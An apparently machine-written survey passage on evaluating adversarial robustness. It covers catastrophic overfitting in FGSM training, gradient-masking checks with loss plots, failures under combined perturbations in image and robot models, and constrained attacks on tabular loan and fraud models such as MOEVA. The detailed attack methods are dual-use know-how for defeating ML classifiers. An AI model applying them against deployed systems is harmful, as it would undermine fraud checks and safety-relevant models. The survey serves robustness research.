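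If the gradient points the wrong way, trying more step lengths is unlikely to help, because every step follows the initial gradient. The tester has to change direction, either by recomputing the gradient along the way or by using an attack that doesn't need gradients.

### Failures between the tested steps

As an input moves along a fixed direction, a neural network's answer can change from right to wrong and back to right. Many FGSM tests can miss these errors because they use only the full step ε, assuming, as is true in a linear model, that a larger change does more harm.

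Suppose a model fails when every colour value moves by 1 to 3 brightness steps in the FGSM direction, but answers correctly from 4 to 8. It would pass a test that tried only 8 steps, or only 4 and 8. Tests of named changes such as rotation can miss failures in the same way, because the angles that fool a classifier can be scattered among harmless ones.

A sweep with evenly spaced steps will catch any failing stretch longer than the spacing, but testers don't know in advance how long those stretches are. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so with a budget of 8/255 the FGSM direction contains only eight altered images, and eight model calls cover them all. Researchers usually let the attacker use fractions of a step as well, which leaves small untested gaps between those images.

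### Catastrophic overfitting

The clearest example comes from adversarial training. Ideally, developers would attack the training images with a strong method such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Training this way can take about ten times as long as ordinary training. FGSM needs only one step, so many developers have tried training with it instead.

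Training on FGSM examples sometimes works, but sometimes the model's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) explains that the model overfits to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to its training images as in ordinary overfitting. It resists FGSM on both training and test images, but it resists few other attacks.

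Gomes trained networks in several ways on CIFAR-10 and tested each with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Against FGSM at 8/255, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
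| Against FGSM at 8/255, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The collapsed model scores 73.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under both stronger attacks. A tester who used only FGSM would rank it far above the PGD-trained model, even though the PGD-trained model is the most robust of the five. The collapsed model also does better than the PGD-trained one on unaltered images, so ordinary accuracy would not reveal the problem either.

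Other groups found nearly the same numbers. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports that an FGSM-trained model scored 78.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD and AutoAttack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.62% and 0.00% for a version that starts each FGSM step from a random point.

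The model in the last row of the table scores higher under FGSM than with no attack, and its score rises further, to 88.5%, at a budget of 16/255. A tester could tell from this that FGSM is overstating the model's robustness, because true robust accuracy can't rise when a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. A black-box attack also showed the problem by cutting accuracy to 1.0% at 8/255.

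FGSM is not always this far off. Gomes also tested eleven published defences, and for nine of them the FGSM score at 8/255 was 6 to 12.5 percentage points above the AutoAttack score. For the other two, the gaps were 32.5 and 37 points. So FGSM gives a reasonable first estimate of robustness for many models, but the score alone doesn't show which models it badly overestimates.

### How the decision boundary changes

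Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network against FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed after about 13 passes through the training images. They tested it with different fractions of the FGSM step. Before the collapse, longer steps lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that.

Cross-sections of the input space showed why. After the collapse, a new decision boundary had appeared along the FGSM direction. Along this line from the original image, the model's prediction became wrong and then correct again before the full step. The original image was also much closer to the boundary than before the collapse.

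Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, describe the same distortion in terms of the loss, which peaked in the middle of the budget. They argue that a large training step puts nearly all the attacked images near the edge of the budget, so the model can learn to classify images correctly there while its loss grows further in. Images with the steepest gradients showed the distortion first, and the collapse did not occur when they shortened the step for these images.

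Trying more step lengths would expose the model's failures in its final state, but not at an intermediate stage of the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed the collapse batch by batch, where a batch is the small group of images that the network learns from at one time. For about 250 batches, accuracy under PGD was falling to zero while short and long FGSM steps had become about equally harmless. In the cross-sections from this stage, no point along the FGSM direction fooled the model, because the failures lay in other directions.

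Another single-step attack, one step of DeepFool, led to a different kind of collapse. DeepFool estimates each image's distance to the boundary and moves just past it, so its step length varies by image. After the collapse, the estimated distances became too short to be useful. Longer steps in the same direction still did more damage and crossed no new boundary, so a tester could have found more failures in that model by going further.

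### Why the collapse happens

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the event in plain FGSM training at 8/255. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The cosine of the angle between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches. Two random directions in a space this large also have a cosine of about zero, so by this measure the training attack matched PGD's direction no better than a random guess would.

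Over the same 100 batches, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The model's score rose even against an attack with three short steps, reaching 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the model, so a few extra gradient steps are not always enough to reveal the failure.

Pan then looked at why training doesn't repair the damage. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss hardly changes along this path, training barely pushes the model back towards the robust weights.

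Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops. Combined with a more complex single-step training method, the reset prevented the collapse in every run, whereas half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training. It also requires regular PGD tests, because FGSM tests would not reveal the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a fixed answer whenever it appears. On training images, their collapsed models did at least as well with the FGSM perturbation as without it. They think the model learns to use the perturbation as a clue to the correct class. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. Use of this clue would explain how the accuracy of one of Gomes's models could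 rise from 71.0% without an attack to 88.5% under FGSM.

Earlier work focused on curvature. Li and Yu found that the error in FGSM's straight-line estimate of the loss jumped when training collapsed. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that a random starting point helps because it shortens the perturbation on average, which makes the estimate more accurate. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, plain FGSM training began to collapse at budgets above 5/255, and a random start only raised that threshold to 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate on few features.

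These accounts fit together reasonably well, since a model that uses the perturbation as a hint will probably also have a sharply curved loss. None of them can yet replace testing the finished model, because the same training recipe can collapse in one case and not in another, as in Gomes's table. In the 2025 paper, a control experiment collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in random seed. *SORA* (2026) reviews many remedies, including random noise, extra penalty terms and adaptive step sizes, but *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls the collapse a central obstacle for fast training.

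### Plotting the loss along one or two directions

Researchers also use fixed directions to look for gradient masking. The simplest plot shows the loss at increasing distances along the gradient. Gomes averaged such curves over many images. In undefended networks the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and in robust ones it rose much less. In networks with masked gradients it rose sharply near the image and then fell, as expected when a short step fools the model but a full step doesn't.

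A plot along two directions shows the loss as a surface over

x + a × d₁ + b × d₂.

The first direction is often the gradient or a known adversarial perturbation, and the second is a random direction at right angles to it. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found a convoluted surface for an FGSM-trained model and a smooth one for a PGD-trained model. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted a defence with random preprocessing and found a surface full of spikes. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother, but it still had a dip where a gradient attack could get stuck. The paper concluded that such a plot would have given strong evidence against the defence's original evaluation.

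An ugly plot is thus a good reason to distrust a gradient attack. A smooth plot is much weaker evidence, although some papers treat it as proof that there is no masking. For a 32-by-32 colour image, a plot with two directions leaves out 3,070 others. Three features are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is

5 − a − b − 6 × sin²(20c),

where all three features start at 0 and each may move by up to 0.1. The model fails if the score drops below zero. A plot over a and b shows a perfectly flat, gently sloping surface that never falls below 4.8. The slope along c is zero at the starting point, so FGSM leaves c alone and also stops at 4.8. Yet the model fails at c = 0.08, where the score is about −1. At the full step, c = 0.1, the score is just above zero again, so a test of c at its limit would miss the failure as well.

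Real networks can behave like this too. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) plotted the loss around four images that had withstood PGD with 200 steps and 20 restarts, but that another attack had broken. The plots covered two directions, the worst perturbation PGD had found and a random one. The surfaces were "rather smooth", although all four images had adversarial examples within the budget. The paper calls this smoothness only weak evidence against masking.

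Label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less confident answers, makes the loss surface smoother, but *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that it can also mask useful gradient directions and inflate the robustness scores of defences that use it. Smoothness also depends on the choice of loss function. In the 2020 comparison, a different loss function gave a smoother surface for the same FGSM-trained model.

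Plots along random directions are the least informative, because the loss usually changes little along them whether or not the model is robust. *DRIFT* (2025) cites a smooth plot along two random directions as evidence that its defence doesn't depend on masking. The loss varied by only about 0.00005 across the plot. According to the description, both directions have length 1 and the plot extends 3/255 along each. Even in images as small as those in CIFAR-10, that changes a typical colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step, and almost any network would look smooth at that scale.

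In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) used plots more convincingly, as one check among several. They showed that their model's loss rose steadily with the length of the FGSM step, which rules out the rise and fall typical of a collapsed model, at least on average along that direction. They also increased the budget of a seven-step PGD attack until accuracy reached zero. They then ran many other attacks, including black-box searches and PGD with 1,000 random restarts. AutoAttack gave the lowest accuracy.

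## Changes that break a model only in combination

A model can withstand each change in a test on its own and still fail when two of them occur together. In a linear model, this happens because the effects add up. In other models, the changes may also interact, so that together they do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

### What a sweep leaves out

To measure the interaction between two changes, a tester needs four scores:

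I = s(both changes) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither)

If I is zero, the effects add up exactly. If I is negative, the changes do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is positive, they do less.

For small changes to a model with a smooth score, a second-order expansion separates what a sweep can measure from what it misses:

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

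Here δᵢ is the change in feature i, and gᵢ is the slope of the score along that feature. The coefficient hᵢᵢ is the rate at which that slope changes as feature i moves, and hᵢⱼ is the rate at which it changes as another feature, j, moves. The last sum runs over all pairs of features and contains the interactions.

A single-feature sweep sets every δ but one to zero, so all the products δᵢδⱼ are zero too. The sweep can be used to estimate gᵢ and hᵢᵢ for each feature, but two models with identical results can have completely different values of hᵢⱼ. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 features, that means estimating 6,144 coefficients and missing the other 4,717,056. The effect of each missing coefficient may be tiny, but the effects can add up. Suppose a model has 100 features, all of them move by 0.1, and hᵢⱼ is −0.1 for every pair. Each pair lowers the score by 0.001, and the 4,950 pairs together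 lower it by about 5.

The expansion doesn't work for a score that jumps. Suppose a traffic-sign reader works if the sign is only tilted or the picture is only darkened, but fails if the sign is tilted at least 20 degrees and the picture is at least 40% darker. Its score is +1 when it works and −1 when it fails.

| Tilt | Normal light | 20% darker | 40% darker | 60% darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
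| 0° | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 10° | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 20° | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 30° | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A sweep over tilt covers the "Normal light" column, and a sweep over darkness covers the 0° row. Both miss the four failures, which lie outside that column and row. The score is flat around the original picture, so every coefficient in the expansion is zero. The interaction at 20° and 40% is −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2, which equals the full change in score from the original picture.

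Ordinary neural network units can produce this pattern. A ReLU unit, for example, can compute max(0, a + b − 1). If a and b each range from 0 to 1, the output is 0 whenever either input is 0, but it reaches 1 when both inputs are 1.

### Rotating and shifting images

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues made the clearest measurement on real networks in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). They rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size (24 pixels for ImageNet, 3 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST). They tested every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all. A model passed on an image only if it classified every version correctly.

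They also tested rotation and translation (shifting) separately. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Translation only | Rotation only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 | 64.2 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 | 17.7 |
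| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 60.42 | 44.98 | 31.42 | 35.8 |

The last column gives a simple prediction of accuracy under combined rotation and translation: the translation accuracy times the rotation accuracy, divided by the accuracy on unaltered images. This assumes that the model still gets an image right under the combination if it does so under each change alone. It also assumes that, among images the model gets right unaltered, failing under rotation is independent of failing under translation.

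For the standard MNIST model, the accuracies are enough to work out how many images, at a minimum, fail only under a combination:

1. Translation alone breaks 100 − 89.80 = 10.20% of the images.
2. Rotation alone breaks 100 − 70.98 = 29.02%.
3. Even if no image is in both groups, they add up to 39.22%. At least 60.78% of the images therefore survive both separate tests.
4. Only 26.02% survive the joint grid, so at least 60.78 − 26.02 = 34.76% fail only when the image is both rotated and shifted.

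The true share of images that fail only under combined changes could be as high as 44.96%, because at most 70.98% of the images pass both separate tests. The translation test already combines horizontal and vertical shifts, so three strict single-feature sweeps would probably have missed even more failures.

These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from interaction. An image may fail because rotation and translation each use up part of the margin, or because one makes the other more harmful. A tester would need the model's scores as well as its right and wrong answers to tell these two cases apart.

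The same calculation gives a minimum of 4.96% for the adversarially trained MNIST model. For the CIFAR-10 model it gives no useful minimum, because rotation alone already breaks three quarters of the images. At most 21.91% of them can fail only under a combination.

On ImageNet, the joint accuracy of 31.42% is close to the 35.8% that would be expected if rotation and translation had independent effects. If few of the images that fail under rotation also fail under translation, those separate failures could produce the joint accuracy without any image failing only under the combination. So the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the data.

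Rotation and translation also push parts of the image out of the frame, which could explain some failures. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas and trained new models on them. The joint grid still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. In this version, ImageNet accuracy was higher than the 9.1% expected if rotation and translation caused errors independently, so the two must often have caused errors on the same images.

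Training on rotated and translated images nearly closed the gap on MNIST. Accuracy rose to 98.66% under translation, 98.23% under rotation and 95.79% under both, so at least 1.10% of images failed only under the combination. The same training helped much less on ImageNet, where accuracy under both changes rose only from 31.42% to 32.90%.

### Grid search, random settings and gradient steps

The 775 settings are only a sample of the possible rotations and shifts. For many ImageNet images, Engstrom and colleagues found several ranges of fooling angles separated by harmless ones, so a finer grid could find more failures. However, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeated some tests with 7,500 settings, and accuracy fell only slightly further. The coarser grid therefore seems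 to find most of the failures.

Engstrom and colleagues compared the grid with searches that need less computation, using the same standard models. One search tried 10 random combinations of angle and shifts and kept the worst. Another started from a random combination and took 200 gradient steps to raise the loss. The table again shows accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

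| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random combination | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Rotation only, 31 angles | 70.98 | 24.71 | 44.98 |
| Full grid, 775 combinations | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

Gradient steps did worse than ten random combinations of angle and shift on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they were about as weak as a single random combination. Plots of the loss against angle and shift show many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST there are also large flat areas with no slope to follow.

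Ten random combinations also broke more CIFAR-10 images than all 31 angles of the rotation sweep, with a third of the model calls. The sweep was slightly stronger on the other two data sets. A tester limited to a few dozen calls may therefore do about as well with random combinations as with a sweep, and can find failures that no sweep would reach.

A full grid is practical here only because there are just three numbers to vary.

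### Combining colour, brightness and rotation

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined more kinds of change. Their attack can shift an image's hue to anywhere on the colour wheel, change its saturation and contrast by up to 30% and its brightness by up to a fifth of the full scale, and rotate it by up to 10 degrees. These are semantic changes, because they alter properties that a person would name, rather than individual pixels. The attack applies them one after another and takes ten gradient steps to choose the strength of each.

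For a standard CIFAR-10 model, they measured how many of the correctly classified images each attack broke:

| Attack | Images broken (%) |
|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4 |
| Rotation | 8.0 |
| Brightness | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.6 |
| Saturation | 1.4 |
| All five, random order | 37.4 |
| All five, optimised order | 53.6 |

The failure rates under the single attacks add up to 28.7%, so at least 24.9% of the images withstood each of those attacks but failed under the combined attack with an optimised order. On ImageNet the same calculation gives a minimum of 6.1%. Not all of these failures may require a combination. The single attacks relied on gradient steps, which Engstrom and colleagues found often miss harmful rotations, so a thorough sweep might have broken some of these images.

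The order of the changes affects the result. Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, but multiplying first gives 0.85. Hsiung and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts the order during the attack by scoring a blend of the possible orders and moving towards those that increase the loss.

They also tested pairs of one semantic change and an ordinary pixel attack within an L-infinity budget. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the combined attack succeeded on 58.2% of the images when the contrast change came first and 48.8% when the pixel attack came first. The other four semantic changes also did more harm when they came first. One likely reason is that a pixel attack that runs last can adapt to the altered image, whereas a later semantic change can spoil the pixel changes already made.

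The pixel attack alone cuts the accuracy of standard models to 0%, so their 0% accuracy against all six attacks can't show whether combining the attacks does more damage. The comparison is more informative for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 53.5% under the pixel attack, 21.3% under the five semantic changes and 3.7% under all six.

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a public leaderboard for these attacks. Its third-placed CIFAR-10 model reached 66.10% under AutoAttack, but only 17.37% under the five semantic changes and 4.88% under all six. The leading model scored 41.92%, 70.33% and 21.70% respectively on the same three tests. It led as would be expected, since the group behind the leaderboard had trained it against these attacks.

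The group also compared how the ten best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench rank under AutoAttack and under composite attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for the semantic changes and 0.38 for all six attacks. Ten models is a small sample, but a high score against pixel attacks is not a reliable guide to robustness against other attacks. A model could drop in the ranking through a weakness to hue alone, so the low correlations aren't evidence that the changes interact.

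### Tests on recent robot models

More recent measurements come from robotics. A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested six such models with six kinds of change. They moved the camera, changed the lighting, shifted the arm's starting position, degraded the image, disturbed the arm's movements and reworded the instruction. At each of three severity levels, they ran each of 400 starting situations seven times, once with each change alone and once with all six together. Each change had the same values in the joint run as it had alone.

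This design allows single and joint runs to be compared within each situation. In an emergent failure, the model passes all six single runs but fails the joint run. In a compensated success, it fails at least one single run but passes the joint run. The table gives both as a percentage of the 400 situations. The last column is the joint success rate minus the share of situations in which the model passed all six single runs.

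| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | −1.00 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.50 | 12.50 | −4.00 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.50 | 13.75 | +0.25 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25 | 13.25 | −7.00 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75 | 11.75 | −11.00 |

Combining the changes altered OpenVLA-OFT's outcome in 27.25% of the situations, but about equally often in each direction, so its overall success rate barely changed.

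Sawada and Kasahara point out that 39 of VLA-JEPA's 52 joint failures at mild severity (75%) were emergent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model passed all six single runs in 88% of the situations. If the joint failures had been spread randomly across the situations, about 88% of them would have counted as emergent.

VLA-JEPA also chooses its actions partly at random, so some of the 39 may have been due to chance. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of the three models that do this, the emergent-failure rates changed by at most 2.25 percentage points. The rates are therefore stable, but the same situations may not fail each time. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT don't choose actions at random, so this randomness can't explain their results.

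Compensated successes occur because the joint run always applies all six changes. An attacker could leave out any change that helps the model, so a full search over combinations would also find every single-change failure. A tester who has only one joint run per situation should therefore keep the single runs too.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Its measure of the gap is a covariance calculated from success rates. A little algebra shows that the gap is negative exactly when

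s(both) < s(first only) × s(second only) / s(neither),

which is the prediction used for rotation and translation above. The measured gap was consistently negative, so pairs did more harm than independent effects would predict. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes this to interaction, but success rates alone can't rule out that the separate effects simply added up past the margin.

In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), losses grew as the number of categories of change rose from one to three. Models strong in a single capability were not necessarily strong on combined tasks. None of these three studies searched for the worst combination, so an attacker could probably do more damage.

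A model can also score low under combined changes because it is vulnerable to just one of them, and such vulnerabilities are common. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot models on 22 types of change made before the task began. Averaged over these types, the models' success rates were 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points lower than under normal conditions.

### Whether combined changes are just larger changes

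One objection to many of these results is that a combined change is simply a bigger change. An image rotated by 30 degrees and shifted by 3 pixels is at the limit for both rotation and shift, while each separate test reaches only one of those limits.

If the threat model allows two changes to use their full ranges at once, robust accuracy has to cover every combination of them, so the joint grid is the correct test. The same holds for an L-infinity budget. But to show that spreading a budget over several changes does more harm than using it all on one, a study has to give both attackers the same total budget.

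Most of the studies above let the combined attack use each change at full strength, including Engstrom and colleagues, Hsiung and colleagues, *LIBERO-Plus*, and Sawada and Kasahara. Sawada and Kasahara's severity scale allows a rough correction for the larger total change. Five of their six changes have a measured size of 2 at mild severity and 4 at medium severity. Five changes of size 2 have a combined L2 size of √5 × 2, or about 4.5, so it would be fairer to compare the mild joint run with the medium single runs than with the mild ones.

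In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested an attacker who splits one budget between two kinds of change, using a fraction β for one and 1 − β for the other. An even split allows rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 1.5 pixels, plus half the usual budget for pixel changes. They compared this attacker with one who picks the more harmful kind of change for each image and uses it at full strength. They had trained the models against both kinds.

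| Data and kinds of change | Accuracy, one kind at full strength | Accuracy, shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation/translation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation/translation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

On MNIST, at least 21.2% of the images withstood full-strength rotation and shifting, and also full-strength changes to pixel values, but were misclassified under a mixture of weaker versions of both. A larger total change can't explain this result if a 30-degree rotation, a 3-pixel shift and the full pixel budget count as equal amounts, though other exchange rates would give other figures.

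Mixing the two pixel norms added little, and a linear model shows why. Let D₁ and D₂ be the largest drops in score that the attacker can cause by spending the whole budget on one kind of change or the other. With a shared budget, the drop is at most

βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂.

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of D₁ and D₂. Neural networks are not linear, but on CIFAR-10 the mixture lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points.

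Rotating or shifting an image by half as much can still do more than half the damage. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simplified statistical setting, combining rotation and translation with pixel changes makes a stronger attack even on a linear classifier. Splitting a fixed budget between types of change strengthens an attack when the first part of each change does most of the harm.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, also strengthened a composite attack while keeping the limits fixed. Their search can use the same change more than once, but it divides the allowed range between the uses, so two rotations get 5 degrees each instead of 10. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeded on 49.1% of images, compared with 35.5% for the earlier composite attack by Hsiung's group.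 Its altered images were also closer to the originals in L2 distance. This shows that a better-chosen combination can succeed more often with a smaller change, but the study compares two composite attacks, so it doesn't measure what a sweep would miss.

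## Inputs whose features are tied together by rules

Unlike changing one pixel in an image, changing one number in a table of loans, patients or network traffic can make its row inconsistent, because other numbers in the row depend on it.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 81 kg has an index of 25.0. If an attacker raises the weight to 84 kg, the index must also rise to 25.9, or the three values will be inconsistent.

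### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose two models read a patient's weight and index, and each answers correctly as long as its score is above zero:

- Model A: 1 − 0.2 × (weight − 81) − 0.5 × (index − 25.0)
- Model B: 1 − 0.4 × (weight − 81) + (index − 25.0)

| Weight and index, at 1.80 m | Can it exist? | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 kg, 25.0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 84 kg, 25.0 | No | 0.4 | −0.2 |
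| 81 kg, 25.9 | No | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| 84 kg, 25.9 | Yes | −0.05 | 0.7 |

A single-feature sweep tests only the two impossible records. Model B fails the sweep even though it handles the real 84 kg patient correctly, and model A passes even though it gets that patient wrong.

Discarding impossible records removes the false alarm but doesn't reveal the failure in model A. When an exact formula links height, weight and index, changing only one of them breaks the formula, unless the change is small enough to be lost in rounding. The sweep then has nothing left to test, and both models pass.

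A tester who controls the software that calculates the index can sweep the weight and let the software update the index, which perturbs both model inputs jointly.

Categorical features cause the same problem. Tables often store a card type as several columns, one per type, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Changing one column produces a card with two types or none, so a valid change must change two columns together.

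### Rules in real data

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, distinguish four kinds of rule. They specify which features an attacker can change, what range each feature has, what type of value it takes, and how features relate to each other. In data from the lender Lending Club, for example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The monthly instalment also has to match the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months T:

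instalment = L × r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. An attacker who raises the amount to $11,000 must also raise the instalment to $365.36. In the system that Simonetto and colleagues describe, a monitor quarantines any record that breaks a rule and returns a rejection, so an attack that changes only the amount fails.

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters how a test handles such rules. They attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, using a gradient attack that can change many features at once. As with a sweep, the person running this attack can ignore the rules, filter the results or build the rules into the search. The budget was the same throughout, and the counts are averages over three random seeds.

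| Treatment of the rules | Valid records that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Ignore them, then discard invalid records | 3.7 |
| Correct the instalment after every step | 2,071.0 |
| Also change only fields that the borrower can influence | 2,832.3 |

Without an attack, the network scored 0.308 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it picks out bad loans. The attack that ignored the rules cut this to 0.105, but only about one in a thousand of its successes was valid. Discarding the invalid ones brought the score back to 0.306, which made the network look hardly vulnerable. When the attack followed the rules from the start, the score fell to 0.105 again.

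The attacker probably did better with fewer fields to change because some of the frozen fields belonged to rules that the correction step didn't cover. This would explain why freezing the fields raised the share of valid records from 78% to 100%. On a data set of online payments, the same restriction cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that much of what that model relied on was outside the attacker's control.

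Filtering can also change which model looks most robust. Under a black-box attack on the payment data, a neural network ranked first of three models before filtering and last afterwards. Its filtered score was 0.432, almost the same as its score of 0.433 without any attack, so the filtered ranking probably reflects ordinary performance more than robustness.

### Gradient attacks with a penalty

To build the rules into a gradient attack, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation:

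| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules | The smaller of their penalties |

A record with 12 open accounts out of 10 in total has a penalty of 2. The attack raises the model's loss L while keeping the sum of the penalties pᵢ low. In simplified form, each step is

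xₖ₊₁ = R(P(xₖ + η × ∇ₓ[L(xₖ, y) − Σᵢ pᵢ(xₖ)])).

Here η is the step length. P brings the record back within the budget, and R repairs features that other features determine. If a step has moved the weight to 84 kg but the index only to 25.3, R overwrites the index with 25.9. A rule such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts" doesn't give a single correct value for R to write, so the attack relies on the penalty to enforce it.

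Repairing a dependent feature is harder when the attacker doesn't know its formula. Intensive-care records, for example, contain severity scores that partly depend on measurements missing from the table. Itzhakev and colleagues train a regression model on ordinary records to predict each dependent feature from the others, and use the prediction as the repaired value. This value is only approximate, and the method doesn't handle circular dependencies between features.

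### MOEVA

Simonetto and colleagues also built an evolutionary attack, MOEVA, which needs no gradient. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the model's probability for the class that the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original record
- the sum of the penalties for broken rules

MOEVA starts with many copies of the original record, because that record is known to be valid. In each round, it mixes the feature values of pairs of records and randomly alters some of the features that the attacker may change. It gives priority to records that no other candidate beats on all three quantities. A record that breaks a rule can therefore survive for a while if it fools the model well, and later changes may make it valid. An attack counts as successful only if the final record fools the model, stays within the budget and has a penalty of zero.

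The 2021 experiments compared these attacks with ordinary PGD on a neural network for the loan data. The table shows the percentage of records for which each attack reached its goals.

| Attack | Fooled the model | Obeyed the rules within the budget | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD, then a solver to repair the result | 0.00 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| PGD with penalties | 22.03 | 61.68 | 9.85 |
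| MOEVA | 99.90 | 100.00 | 97.48 |

The solver moved some records back to valid values, but the model then classified them correctly. On a botnet data set with 360 rules relating its features, PGD with penalties never succeeded, while MOEVA succeeded on every record. Simonetto and colleagues suggest that PGD failed because the many penalty terms pull the gradient in conflicting directions.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

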